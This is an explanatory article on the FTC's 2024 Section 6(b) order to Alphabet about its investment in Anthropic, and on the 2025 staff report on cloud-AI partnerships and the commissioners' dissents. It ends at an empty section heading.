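# The FTC's 2024 order to Alphabet about its investment in Anthropic

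## Google's investment in Anthropic and the order of January 2024

On January 25, 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, ordered Google's parent company, Alphabet, to hand over the contracts, reasoning and internal analyses behind its investment in Anthropic. Anthropic develops the Claude AI models. As part of the same study, the FTC also sent orders to Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. The five respondents were the parties to three partnerships: Google with Anthropic, Amazon with Anthropic, and Microsoft with OpenAI.

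The order mattered because US merger law had not brought these contracts before the FTC. Companies must normally report large acquisitions to the government before completing them. Google and Amazon, however, had invested through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares at a startup's next funding round. Nylen (2024) explained in *FTC sends subpoenas to Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon amid antitrust concerns* that investors need not report such notes until they convert. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, criticised the technology companies for structuring their deals to avoid notification. Lent, Martino and colleagues (2024), lawyers at the firm Skadden, wrote more neutrally in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Partnerships, Signaling Intensified Focus on Emerging Tech* that the structure of the investments meant the companies had no duty to report them. Outsiders knew about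 Google's deal only from press releases and newspaper stories, which gave sums of money but little about what Google received in return.

### Why Anthropic needed Google, and what Google paid

Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's largest ongoing need is computing power. To train a model, developers pass an enormous amount of text through it and adjust billions of internal numbers. Each answer the trained model then gives a user, a process called inference, takes more computing. Ordinary processors handle this work poorly, so developers use chips that perform many calculations in parallel, either graphics processors (GPUs) from firms such as Nvidia or chips built only for AI, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

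Most developers rent these chips from a cloud provider, a company that sells the use of its data centres over the internet. Google is one of the three largest, with Amazon and Microsoft. When the FTC's Office of Technology staff wrote their report on the study, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), developers could get TPUs only by renting them through Google's cloud. The staff report also cites press reports of developers waiting months for servers with AI chips, and an April 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei said that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that the cost would rise to $5 or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's needs have grown a great deal since. In October 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would have access to up to one million TPUs, and to well over a gigawatt of computing capacity during 2026.

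Google also builds its own AI models, the Gemini family, through its Google DeepMind division. It was therefore Anthropic's supplier, investor and competitor, and most of the FTC's questions arise from that combination.

The partnership became public on February 3, 2023, when Google Cloud (2023) announced that Anthropic had chosen it as "preferred cloud provider" and that it would build large clusters of TPUs and GPUs for Anthropic to use. The announcement contained nothing about an investment. In its own notice, Anthropic described a plan to develop AI computing systems with Google. Mollman (2023), in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*, cited a *Financial Times* report that Google was paying $300 million for roughly a tenth of Anthropic. By autumn, Google was reported to have invested $550 million earlier that year.

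On October 27, 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed a much larger deal, in which Google would invest up to $2 billion. *Google agrees to invest up to $2 billion in OpenAI rival Anthropic* (Hu and Mehta, 2023) reported that $500 million was paid upfront and $1.5 billion would follow over time. Bloomberg's *Google to Invest $2 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic, WSJ Says* (2023) added that the investment took the form of a convertible note and, citing one unnamed person, that Anthropic had earlier signed a multi-year cloud contract with Google worth more than the note. The two investments total $2.55 billion, which FTC staff took from the *Wall Street Journal* and later used as the headline figure for the partnership in their report. That figure includes money that Google had promised but not yet paid in October 2023.

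In September 2023, Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic and described itself as Anthropic's "primary cloud provider". According to Bloomberg's sources, Google knew that summer that Anthropic was looking for money but was reluctant to commit as much as Amazon did, and the Amazon deal still surprised some people inside Google. Two weeks after Google's own October deal became public, Google Cloud announced in *Google Announces Expansion of AI Partnership with Anthropic* (2023) that Anthropic would use Google's newest TPUs for inference. Two rivals in cloud computing were now financing and supplying the same developer. Nobody outside the companies could tell whether either had secured rights that shut out the other.

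### The 6(b) power

The FTC issued its orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the 1914 law that created the agency. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* allows the FTC to require companies whose business affects commerce, except banks and a few other kinds of firm, to file special reports or answer specific questions in writing. The questions may cover a company's organisation, conduct, practices, management and relations with other companies, which would include an investment partnership. The FTC may require answers under oath, and it sets the deadline and can extend it.

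The January orders were 6(b) orders, which are legally distinct from subpoenas, although several news reports called them subpoenas. In a memo on its own powers, the FTC (2025) describes subpoenas and civil investigative demands as tools for investigating possible violations. With a 6(b) order, it can also study a market without a specific law-enforcement purpose, so it did not have to suspect Alphabet of anything.

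A 6(b) order differs from merger review mostly in timing. In a merger review, the companies must notify the government and wait before closing the deal. If officials make a "second request" for documents, the wait grows longer, and closing without complying is illegal. A 6(b) order doesn't delay a deal, so Google could keep paying Anthropic the rest of the $2 billion while it prepared its answers. To block or unwind the investment, the FTC would have had to bring a case.

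The answers could still help the FTC bring a case. Nylen noted that the agency may use what it learns in a 6(b) study to open an investigation or assist one already under way. Slaughter told an FTC workshop on the day of the launch that studying a market was no substitute for enforcing the law. Many studies end in a report. Alphabet had already been part of one study, which the FTC began in 2020 to examine acquisitions that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had not had to report. In 2021 the FTC published a count of 616 such transactions.

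A company that objects to a 6(b) order can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel it. If the company does not answer, the FTC can send a notice of default and, after thirty days, the company owes a penalty for each further day. Section 10 of the *Federal Trade Commission Act* originally set this penalty at $100 a day, and the FTC now adjusts the amount for inflation. That amount is small for Alphabet, and the criminal penalties in the same section put more pressure on it to comply. The FTC can ask a court to order compliance, and anyone who then refuses to answer faces a fine or up to a year in prison. For a wilful false statement in a required report, the maximum is three years.

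The law gives companies strong protection against publicity. Section 6(f) lets the FTC publish what it collects when that serves the public interest, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial and financial information. The FTC may share such material with other law-enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential. Under Section 21, if a company marks a document confidential and the FTC disagrees, the FTC must give the company at least ten days' written notice before releasing it, and the company can go to court to stop the release. Section 21(d) lets the FTC publish the results of a study, but not in a form that exposes a company's trade secrets or confidential business information. Congress can see the material, though the FTC must tell the company when Congress asks for anything marked confidential.

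Because of these limits, the staff combined the companies' answers or removed names wherever confidentiality required it. Many of their footnotes cite internal papers only as "Respondent Document Submission." A reader can learn that one cloud provider held a certain right or wrote a certain memo without learning whether it was Google.

### The five specifications

Appendix A of the FTC's staff report reproduces the agency's demands as a template, with "[PARTNER COMPANY]" where an order would name the other party, which in Alphabet's case is Anthropic. The answers are not public. The five demands, which the FTC calls specifications, are more specific in this text than in the agency's press release. For example, the release says the fourth is about competition for AI inputs, while the full text of that demand begins with exclusivity.

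Specification 1 required every agreement behind the investment or partnership, including term sheets, schedules and side letters. These would show the price at which Google's notes converted into shares, any conditions on the unpaid $1.5 billion, and whether the investment and the cloud contract depended on each other. Alphabet also had to explain each strategic reason for the deal that the company or any of its officers, directors or employees had discussed. Google's reasons needed explaining because it was funding a competitor to Gemini. It may have wanted a large cloud customer, a counterweight to Microsoft and OpenAI, a prominent user for its TPUs, or just a good return. Those motives have different consequences for competition, and the company's documents could show which of them mattered.

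Specification 2 covered Alphabet's influence over Anthropic. The FTC asked how far Alphabet took part in Anthropic's decisions about launching or ending products, setting prices, granting access and hiring staff. It also asked for the dates, subjects and participants of regular meetings, and any governance rights, such as board seats, that Alphabet held or might exercise. An investor can have influence through a right it has never used. Alphabet needed to supply only documents "sufficient to show" the facts, a lighter burden than producing everything. The answers could establish whether Google had any say over Claude or was closer to a passive shareholder that also sold Anthropic computing services.

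Specification 3 required Alphabet to produce all analyses prepared for senior management about the deal's likely impact on competition, on other companies, on Alphabet's own market position and on its investment plans, including studies by outside consultants and by Anthropic. These were probably the most candid documents the order covered. Executives deciding whether to spend $2 billion would want to know what the investment would do for Google Cloud, whether a stronger Claude would hurt Gemini, and what would happen if Anthropic went to Amazon instead. Documents written before the deal are better evidence of their expectations than anything Alphabet wrote for the FTC afterwards.

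Specification 4 is the longest, and the only one with a starting date. It covered senior management's documents from January 1, 2022, thirteen months before the partnership became public, and so took in the period when Google was presumably still deciding whether to invest. The FTC asked about:

- any agreement or expectation of exclusivity between Alphabet and Anthropic;
- privileged access in either direction, which could mean early use of Claude models for Google or first call on scarce TPUs for Anthropic;
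- restrictions on Anthropic's freedom to set prices and terms, or to decide who may use its products;
- competitive conditions in cloud computing and generative AI, including chips and training data, and the use of cloud services in AI products;
- Alphabet's willingness and ability to supply cloud services or AI products to other companies.

The final item also concerns companies other than Google and Anthropic. If Google had too few TPUs to meet demand and reserved them for Anthropic, which it partly owned, this would harm other AI developers, who were not party to the deal and might never learn why they had to wait. Discussions of supply limits and pricing among Google's managers could show whether this happened.

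Specification 5 required Alphabet to turn over whatever it had given any other government for an inquiry into the same matters. The FTC could then check whether the company had described the deal consistently to each government. The demand soon had a practical use, because the UK's competition authority began looking at Google and Anthropic while the FTC was still collecting answers.

### The vote, the deadline and the answers

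The commissioners voted 3-0 to issue the orders. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, said the study would examine whether partnerships pursued by dominant companies "risk distorting innovation and undermining fair competition". *FTC launches inquiry into artificial intelligence deals such as Microsoft's OpenAI partnership* (O'Brien, 2024) reported that at the workshop that day Khan spoke of firms that might "exert undue influence or gain privileged access", which is close to the language of Specifications 2 and 4. She was more specific in February, when, according to Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024), she was looking for evidence that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had demanded cloud spending, board seats or exclusivity in return for their money. Google and Anthropic declined to comment on the day of the launch.

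Each company had 45 days from receiving its order to respond, which put the deadline at about mid-March 2024, but the respondents kept supplying information through September. The FTC staff wrote that they had kept the orders to five narrow specifications for speed, because the partnerships were changing during the study. The FTC released its report on January 17, 2025, just under a year after the study began. That was quick by the agency's standards, since it was still finishing studies from 2021 and 2022 when it started this one.

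Alphabet's answers have never been published, including the contracts it submitted, its stated reasons for the investment and its executives' analyses. The FTC's staff report draws on them only in combination with the submissions of the other four respondents.

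## What the staff report disclosed about Google and Anthropic

Section 4 of the staff report covers the terms of the three partnerships in about thirteen pages. It names Google only a handful of times, and those passages mostly repeat what newspapers had already reported. The new material came from the respondents' internal documents. Because of the confidentiality rules, FTC staff attributed nearly all of it to "the partnerships", "multiple partnerships" or "at least one" partnership.

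These wordings support different conclusions about Google. The study covered three partnerships, two of them with Anthropic, so a term found in "multiple" partnerships must appear in at least one of Anthropic's, though that could be the one with Amazon. A term found in "at least one" partnership could appear only in the one between Microsoft and OpenAI. FTC staff warn in a footnote that each term may not apply to each partnership, so even a statement about "the partnerships" may not apply to Google's. The text under a general heading is also often narrower than the heading. For example, under one heading about cloud providers' access to performance and financial data, most of the evidence comes from "at least one" provider.

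Staff also redacted parts of the passages they published. An FTC blog post published with the report quotes a cloud provider on the discounts that large customers receive, with the size of the discount and the product blacked out. Some redactions in Section 4 remove the finding itself. For example, one partnership gave the cloud provider a say in something that is redacted in the public version.

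When the staff report does not name a company, a footnote sometimes cites a public source that identifies it. For example, staff wrote that one partnership allows a provider to be described as its partner's primary cloud provider, and the footnote cites Amazon's announcement. Most of the statements that can be matched to a company this way concern Amazon or Microsoft.

The table sorts the main findings by how firmly they attach to Google and Anthropic.

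| Finding | How staff attributed it | What follows for Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| $2.55 billion investment | To the pair by name, from press reports | A reported total that includes promised money |
| Cloud commitment of at least $3 billion | To the pair by name, from press reports | A reported minimum, without the contract's conditions |
| Non-voting shares | To Google and Amazon by name, from press reports | Google has a financial interest, generally without a vote |
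| Sale of Claude on the provider's cloud | To the partnerships, with a footnote to Google's service | Google sells access to Claude |
| Revenue sharing | To all three in press reports, to "multiple" in documents | Reported for Google, at an unknown rate |
| Discounted computing | To the partnerships | Probable, at an unknown price |
| Access to model technology | To "multiple partnerships" | True of Google's deal, Amazon's or both |
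| Access to financial and performance data | To the partnerships, with examples from "at least one" | Possible, in unknown detail |
| Chip co-development | To the partnerships, with Amazon and Microsoft as named examples | Plausible, without a named example |
| Advance notice of decisions | To "at least one" partnership | Unknown |
| Parity with the developer's own service | To "at least one" partnership | Unknown |
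| Exchanged employees | To "at least one" partnership | Unknown |
| Training on a partner's model outputs | To "at least one" provider | Unknown |
| Plan to resell or reuse infrastructure | To one unnamed provider | Unknown |

### What staff attributed to Google by name

FTC staff listed investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft, $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google, so Google's was the smallest, at about a tenth of the total. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. A general statement about the partnerships may therefore describe arrangements much larger and older than Google's.

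The second figure is Anthropic's cloud commitment, a contractual promise to spend a set amount on a cloud provider's services. Staff reported a commitment of "at least $3 billion" to Google and took the number from the *Wall Street Journal*. The article, *Tech Giants Spend Billions on AI Startups* (Jin and Dotan, 2023), described large technology companies that invest in AI startups while charging them for computing. The staff report does not give the length of Google's contract, the yearly minimum or the penalty for spending less.

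Staff also stated that Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, citing a 2024 *Time* article. These shares gain value if Anthropic does, but generally give their holder no vote in its decisions. *Inside Google's Investment in the A.I. Start-Up Anthropic*, a *New York Times* article based on court filings, later reported that Google also had no board seat or right to send a board observer. Google therefore lacked the most obvious means of control, but a contract could still give it influence, such as through a right to advance notice or to a new model on its release date.

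In a footnote to their discussion of AI models sold through cloud platforms, FTC staff cite instructions for using Claude on Vertex AI, the Google service through which businesses rent models. Google's customers can therefore choose between Claude and Google's own Gemini on the same platform.

### Circular spending

The staff use "circular spending" to mean investment money that returns to the investor as payment for its cloud services. The FTC press release describes commitments to spend "a large portion" of the investment with the partner that invested it. According to reported figures, Anthropic's commitment to Google was even larger, exceeding Google's whole investment by at least $450 million. By late October 2023, Google had reportedly paid in only $1.05 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend nearly three times that amount.

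Anthropic could pay its Google cloud bill with money from customers and other investors, as well as with the money Google had invested. Either way, Google pays for shares and receives cloud revenue.

How much this reduces Google's net outlay depends on what the services cost to provide. Suppose Google pays the full $2.55 billion, Anthropic spends exactly $3 billion on Google Cloud, and each dollar of service costs Google 60 cents. The 60 cents is invented, because Google's real cost is not public. Google then spends $1.8 billion providing the services and keeps $1.2 billion from the contract. That reduces its net outlay to $1.35 billion, and it still owns all its shares. If Anthropic failed and the shares became worthless, Google would have lost a little over half of what it invested.

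The result depends heavily on the invented number. If Google gave a steep discount and spent 90 cents to earn each dollar of revenue, it would keep only $300 million from the contract, and its net outlay would be $2.25 billion. The example also assumes that Google could not have earned the $1.2 billion from someone else. AI chips were scarce in 2023, so Google might have sold much of the same capacity to other customers. In that case, the contract with Anthropic added less than $1.2 billion.

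Anthropic could also have failed before it had spent the $3 billion. FTC staff quote an internal document in which one cloud provider considered this risk for its own partner. The provider thought the downside was limited because it could resell the infrastructure or use it internally. Staff do not identify the provider. The same reasoning would apply to any cloud company with a waiting list, including Google, so it is not evidence that Google wrote the document.

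Some observers also worried about the investor's accounts. The investor records its stake as an asset and the startup's payments as revenue. Wallstreetcn's *Everyone is learning from Microsoft and Nvidia!* (2023), a digest of the *Journal*'s reporting, quoted the venture capitalist Bill Gurley, who warned that a company could inflate its revenue this way. Christopher Armstrong, an accounting professor at Stanford, considered such deals acceptable if they had a legitimate business purpose beyond raising revenue. Anthropic plainly needed the computing, so Gurley's worry is less pressing here. Investors also said that Google had made similar paired deals with many smaller startups.

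#### Were the investment and the cloud contract one bargain?

In August 2023, two months before Google's $2 billion deal with Anthropic, Google Cloud vice-president Kevin Ichpurani said that the company's investments and cloud contracts were separate agreements and that each investment had to stand on its own merits, according to Wallstreetcn. FTC staff recorded a similar claim from "at least one" provider, which said that one team decided whether to invest and another negotiated cloud spending.

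Staff contrasted this claim with internal documents suggesting that "multiple respondents may view investments as linked to cloud spending commitments". In one document, a cloud provider listed the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership.

This is good evidence that some companies considered the two contracts together. It is much weaker evidence that Google did, because "multiple respondents" could mean two of the five companies, possibly Microsoft and OpenAI. The public claim and the internal documents can also both be accurate, since two teams may negotiate two separate contracts that senior executives regard as parts of one bargain.

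The order of the two deals also doesn't show whether they were linked. Bloomberg reported that the cloud contract came first, so Google already had the promise of $3 billion when it committed the $2 billion. That makes it harder to argue that the investment secured the contract. But Google had also invested earlier in 2023, and Anthropic may have signed the contract in the hope of more investment. Only the agreements, which remain confidential, could show a link.

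Google's later dealings with Anthropic have combined investment with computing. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) reported a $10 billion Google investment alongside an expansion of Anthropic's computing deal with Google and the chip company Broadcom.

### Terms staff described for the partnerships generally

A cloud provider can earn money from an AI developer's own sales, as well as from shares and cloud fees. Press reports had described revenue sharing in all three partnerships, including a share of what developers earn through their own application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software send requests to a model. FTC staff wrote that internal documents confirmed revenue sharing in multiple partnerships. If the press reports were right about Google, it could profit from Claude even when a customer bought access directly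 from Anthropic. The percentage is not public.

In return, the developers got discounts on computing, some of them significantly larger than certain discounts the providers advertised. Staff calculated that Google publicly offered about 56% off some GPU services to customers who committed for three years. Anthropic may have received a larger discount, but staff give no figure for it. Staff had not asked what other large customers paid in private deals, so they could not tell whether the partnerships got the developers better prices than those customers received.

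Multiple partnerships also gave the cloud provider access to some of the developer's core technology, which in this business means models, training methods and source code. At least one of Anthropic's two investors therefore had some access to its core technology. In certain cases the provider could test or commercialise what it received. One provider called its partnership a "bridge" that would let it learn how to build advanced models. That description doesn't seem to fit Google well, since Google had owned DeepMind since 2014 and was already building Gemini, but the report doesn't include enough detail to check which provider said it.

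Staff found that business information also flowed to the providers. At least one saw its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the exchange of financial and performance data. The information was also used to plan data centres, and one provider wrote that its partnership gave it a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI infrastructure would need. Google would have known some of this anyway, since it could see how much computing Anthropic rented from Google Cloud. It would have learned much more about demand for a competitor to Gemini from data on Anthropic's direct sales or its sales through Amazon.

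The evidence on chips is more specific, but it mostly concerns companies other than Google. In co-development, an AI developer tests a provider's chips and suggests changes, and the provider gets chips better suited to large models. Anthropic has publicly described such work with Amazon on its Trainium chips, and OpenAI has described similar work with Microsoft on the Maia chip. FTC staff gave no comparable example for Google's TPUs. Anthropic has used TPUs and planned in 2023 to develop computing systems with Google, but neither fact shows that Anthropic's engineers helped design TPUs.

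One provider also wanted to keep a major AI developer from training its models solely on a competitor's chips. Both Google and Amazon would have had reason to want this in Anthropic's case, since each supplied it with chips of its own design.

### Terms staff found in at least one partnership

Some of the most consequential terms in Section 4 are also the hardest to attribute to a particular partnership. At least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the AI developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. FTC staff thought that such rights might let providers influence developers, but added that companies had used them to varying extents. A right to notice could be a formality, or it could let a provider prepare a competing product before the public knew about a decision.

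A parity provision requires an AI developer to offer its models through a partner on conditions as good as those it offers elsewhere. In at least one partnership, this effectively bound the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud level with those on its own API. It could not release a new model on its own service first. Nor could it keep a substantially better version there to attract customers. One provider had sought parity in several respects:

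- the release dates of models and updates;
- features, support and regional availability;
- prices;
- the pay that salespeople earned for selling the models;
- marketing.

The provider described the release dates as its "core ask". If Anthropic had owed this kind of parity to both Google and Amazon, it would have had to release each new Claude model on both clouds at once. Staff did not disclose whether Anthropic owed parity to either company.

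At least one partnership also let the companies exchange employees, who could join a team at the other company and spend most of their time there. One respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. The developers benefited too, since they could call on the provider's engineers when servers failed or a model ran badly on the provider's platform.

Training data could move in both directions between providers and AI developers. At least one provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. A model can learn a lot from a stronger model's answers, and the provider expected the data to speed up its work. In at least one case, an AI developer sought, or planned to seek, data from its provider's own products. FTC staff did not connect either finding to Google, though both would matter a great deal if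 they concerned Google, which has a competing model and enormous amounts of data from search and other services.

The public examples of exclusivity and board representation concern Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019 and built a supercomputer solely for it. Microsoft also held an observer seat on OpenAI's board until it gave the seat up in 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Google had no such exclusive cloud deal, since Anthropic also rented computing from Amazon. However, staff wrote that multiple partnerships limited how far the AI developer could share certain benefits with other cloud providers or companies. At least one of Anthropic's two partnerships must therefore have contained such a limit, but the public version of the report does not show whether it was Google's.

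## The report's competition concerns and the commissioners' disagreement

In Section 5 of their report, FTC staff named three "areas to watch" where the partnerships could affect competition: access to computing and skilled people, the cost of switching cloud providers, and the flow of sensitive information from AI developers to the companies that fund them.

Staff wrote on the report's cover that they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law, and in a footnote that they used the word "market" in its everyday sense. In an antitrust case, the FTC would usually have to define a market, meaning the set of products that buyers treat as substitutes, because a seller's power depends on what its customers could buy instead. For example, Google is the only supplier of TPUs but one of several suppliers of AI computing, and staff did not choose between such definitions. Their confidential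 evidence came only from the five respondents, and they wrote that judging the effects on competition would require facts from other companies too. The companies most likely to have suffered, such as startups that could not get chips, received no orders.

### Access to computing and talent

Google, Amazon and Microsoft each invested in a developer that depends on the company for computing, and each also sells computing to that developer's rivals. Staff were concerned that a share in the partner's success might lead a cloud provider to serve its partner first and make other developers pay more or wait longer. Staff also described a risk to rival cloud providers. If a contract ties a large developer to one cloud, the others lose a customer they may need in order to grow.

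The evidence mostly shows that AI chips were scarce. In July 2024 Microsoft told investors that it was "constrained on AI capacity", and Amazon described a similar shortage that October. One provider wrote internally that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of its GPUs and that steep discounts encouraged them to hoard. In 2023 a provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of GPU capacity but couldn't commit to long contracts. Staff did not know whether that provider's capacity had improved since.

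A shortage does not show that the partnerships caused the startups' trouble, because a provider with no stake in any AI developer might also prefer customers who sign long contracts. The FTC would need evidence that a provider refused or delayed sales to protect its partner, and that the affected customers had no good substitute. Staff wrote that the concern depends on the available substitutes, the importance of the product and the state of competition among cloud providers and developers.

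Google alone decided who got TPUs, but a developer it turned away could still try to rent Nvidia's GPUs from Amazon, Microsoft or a smaller company. The small size of Google's early stake in Anthropic also limited its incentive to turn developers away for Anthropic's sake. Newspapers put the stake at about a tenth, so an extra dollar of profit at Anthropic would be worth about ten cents to Google, whereas a dollar of profit lost on a cloud customer would cost Google the whole dollar.

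That comparison changes when demand for Google's chips exceeds supply, because Google then gives up little by choosing Anthropic over another buyer. The comparison also leaves out any revenue sharing. But Google owns all of Gemini, so if it had to ration TPUs, it would have more reason to keep them for its own models than to favour Claude, and rationing could hurt Anthropic as easily as help it.

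Staff also asked whether the partnerships might concentrate scarce AI researchers in a few firms. Their evidence is thin. Respondents' documents show that these researchers were hard to find, but the examples of talent moving to cloud providers came from deals outside the three partnerships. One was Google's August 2024 deal with the chatbot company Character.AI, which reportedly brought its chief executive to Google to help lead work on Gemini. The public version of the report describes no term that stops Anthropic's researchers from taking jobs elsewhere.

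### Switching costs

A cloud provider's contract or technology can make it harder for competitors to win a developer's business. A developer that has committed to spending with one provider still owes the promised amount if it moves its work to a competitor. It may also face limits on dealing with other cloud providers and egress fees for moving its data out. FTC staff thought a developer might accept a longer commitment than it wanted because the provider offered it together with investment and scarce computing power.

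Switching clouds can be technically difficult because software written for one type of chip may not run on another. Nvidia's CUDA platform works only with Nvidia's chips, and Amazon's Neuron tools only with Amazon's. Staff cited OpenAI as an example of a slow move between clouds. Microsoft announced in July 2019 that OpenAI would move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Seventeen months later, an OpenAI employee labelled a change to the company's public code "move to azure", and staff inferred that the migration was still under way. One label in the code for an old model is weak evidence about the whole company. The example also involves a developer moving to its partner's cloud, and leaving a partner's cloud might be easier or harder.

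Staff gave more detail about Anthropic's ties to Amazon than its ties to Google. They cited press reports that Anthropic had promised to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, and that adopting Amazon's Trainium chips could lock it into Amazon's servers. The same reasoning applies to Google's TPU chips. If Anthropic left Google's cloud, it would lose access to those chips, and its engineers would have to adapt any software written for them.

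Having two suppliers makes Anthropic less dependent on either one. It can send new work to Amazon if Google raises its prices, and because its engineers have experience with both companies' chips, shifting work between them should cost less than starting with a new provider. But Anthropic has made spending commitments to both, which leaves less of its business open to a third cloud. Lock-in to Amazon could also shut Google out. In November 2024 Amazon announced that it would be Anthropic's "primary training partner", and the more Anthropic built around Amazon's Trainium chips, the harder it would be for Google to win that work. Anthropic still made a large TPU agreement with Google in October 2025.

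The size of the commitments also matters, because a promise to spend restricts a developer only if it would otherwise have spent less with that provider. Anthropic's reported commitment to Amazon averages $800 million a year, far less than the $5 or $10 billion that Dario Amodei expected a single model to cost. If he was roughly right, Anthropic could have met Amazon's minimum and still sent most of its work elsewhere. The public can't do the same calculation for the $3 billion promised to Google because the length of that contract has not been disclosed. For an antitrust case, the FTC would need to know that length, estimate what leaving would cost Anthropic, and show that the contracts kept enough business from competing clouds to weaken them.

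### Sensitive information

Staff worried that a cloud provider might use what it learns as a developer's supplier and investor to improve its own competing models. They had better evidence for this concern than for their others, because the respondents' documents show that providers did receive technical and business information. One provider wrote that by working with its partner it could "more quickly learn the 'art'" of refining models, and that waiting for its own models to mature would be risky. Another document described the danger of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research. One provider noted that its partner still saw it as a competitive threat. Staff attributed none of these documents to Google.

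A more limited version of the concern applies even if Google sees no confidential documents. Because Google sells both Claude and Gemini on Vertex AI, it can see which of them its customers use. Staff found that at least one provider compared the use of its own models with the use of other companies' models and based business decisions on the results. Such data could help a provider copy the types of model that sell well. But Google gets this data from owning the platform, and would have it about any developer selling through Vertex AI, including those in which it holds no shares.

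To build a case, the FTC would have to find out what information the Gemini team received, whether the team used it, and how that harmed competition. Harm is hard to show because a company that learns from a rival may make a better or cheaper product. It would be clearer if Anthropic had held back research for fear of being copied, or if the two companies had used what they knew to avoid competing on price. Staff suggested measuring the partners' advantage by finding out what cloud providers outside the partnerships already know, but did not do this themselves.

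### The vote and Khan's wording

The five commissioners voted unanimously on January 17, 2025 to release the report, three days before the change from the Biden to the Trump administration (Weber and Levesque 2025, *Cloud service-AI partnerships*). The vote let staff publish their work but did not adopt their views as the FTC's own.

In the FTC press release, Khan said the report sheds light on how partnerships by large technology companies "can create lock-in", deprive startups of key inputs and reveal sensitive information. Staff had written that the partnerships "could" raise switching costs, and referred to "potential lock-in effects". Khan didn't claim that any of the three partnerships had locked anyone in, but her "can" implies that such partnerships are known to be capable of it, while staff left open whether these contracts would have that effect. Someone who read only her quotation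 would think staff had established more than they had, especially about startups. Staff had documented a shortage there but hadn't traced it to a partnership. Her wording is closest to the evidence on sensitive information.

The press release also announced that Khan "will be issuing a statement", but she does not appear to have published one. The FTC's online list of public statements about AI includes Ferguson's and Holyoak's statements on the study but none on it by the commission's three Democrats, Khan, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The list does include Khan's statements on other matters from around the same time. If the list is complete, no member of the Democratic majority answered the Republicans' objections in writing.

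### Ferguson's objection to Section 5

Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became chair days later, voted to publish the report because he thought Congress, state officials and the public deserved to understand the partnerships. He valued what staff had learned from company documents. But in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), he dissented from including Section 5 and told readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". His fellow Republican Melissa Holyoak joined him.

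He argued that the study was quick and covered only three partnerships. He conceded that speed may have been appropriate in such a fast-moving industry, but said it ruled out broad conclusions about the industry or even the partnerships themselves. He noted that staff hedged throughout Section 5 and said that analyzing competitive effects was outside the report's scope. He concluded that the FTC should not have published their speculation.

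Staff did not draw the broad conclusions that Ferguson said the study could not support. They wrote, for instance, that a provider "might consider" limiting access to computing, and that the effect of the partnerships on talent was an open question. His remaining objection is that a government agency should not publish guesses, however carefully it words them. This has some merit, because readers may take a possibility raised by the FTC as a warning about a particular company, and because the qualifications can quickly be lost, as Khan's quotation shows.

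Section 5 also contains evidence, though, in internal documents about the GPU shortage, the fear of cloning and the comparison of rival models' usage. A reader who followed Ferguson's advice would miss these. His objection is strongest against the passage on talent, where staff had little evidence connecting the partnerships to the harm. It is weakest on sensitive information, because the transfers did happen and only their consequences were uncertain.

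Ferguson wrote that AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the large technology companies, and that the FTC must ensure these companies "do not control AI innovators" as a way to blunt that challenge. He also warned that hasty regulation could strangle the technology or drive it abroad. These views are consistent with each other and with wanting more evidence before acting. But anyone investigating whether Google controlled Anthropic would have to ask about computing, contracts and information, which are the subjects of the section he wanted left out.

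### Holyoak's three tests and her question about speech

In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) viewed the report as a whole more favorably. She had previously dissented from what she called misguided 6(b) analysis, but thought this study gave the public a "more granular understanding" of the partnerships than it had before. She wrote that the report left no doubt about the significant roles of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in shaping AI products and markets. She also dissented from Section 5 and shared Ferguson's concerns, and he joined her statement.

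Holyoak also proposed future research into whether agreements between cloud providers and AI developers might contain terms or design requirements meant to change consumer products in ways that restrict free speech. She gave three reasons: companies use generative AI in content moderation where users can't see it, some cloud companies had in her view censored certain viewpoints, and some firms had made commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop AI. She did not cite a term in any of the three partnerships that restricted speech, so her question was at least as speculative as staff's areas to watch, although she offered it only as a subject for study.

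Two weeks later, in a speech to competition lawyers titled *A New Season at the FTC*, Holyoak (2025) said that documents, testimony and economics must together demonstrate a violation before she would bring a case. The AI study had gathered many documents but little testimony or economic evidence. Its orders also produced written answers from the companies, and staff disclaimed any formal economic analysis.

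In the same speech, Holyoak pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model apparently matched ChatGPT's quality at a fraction of the cost. She said its launch had upset expectations about which firms were leading. If developers can build strong models cheaply, control over large supplies of chips matters less, which would weaken staff's first concern. Anthropic's later demand for TPUs suggests that cheaper methods did not remove the need for enormous amounts of computing.

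### The charge that the study found nothing

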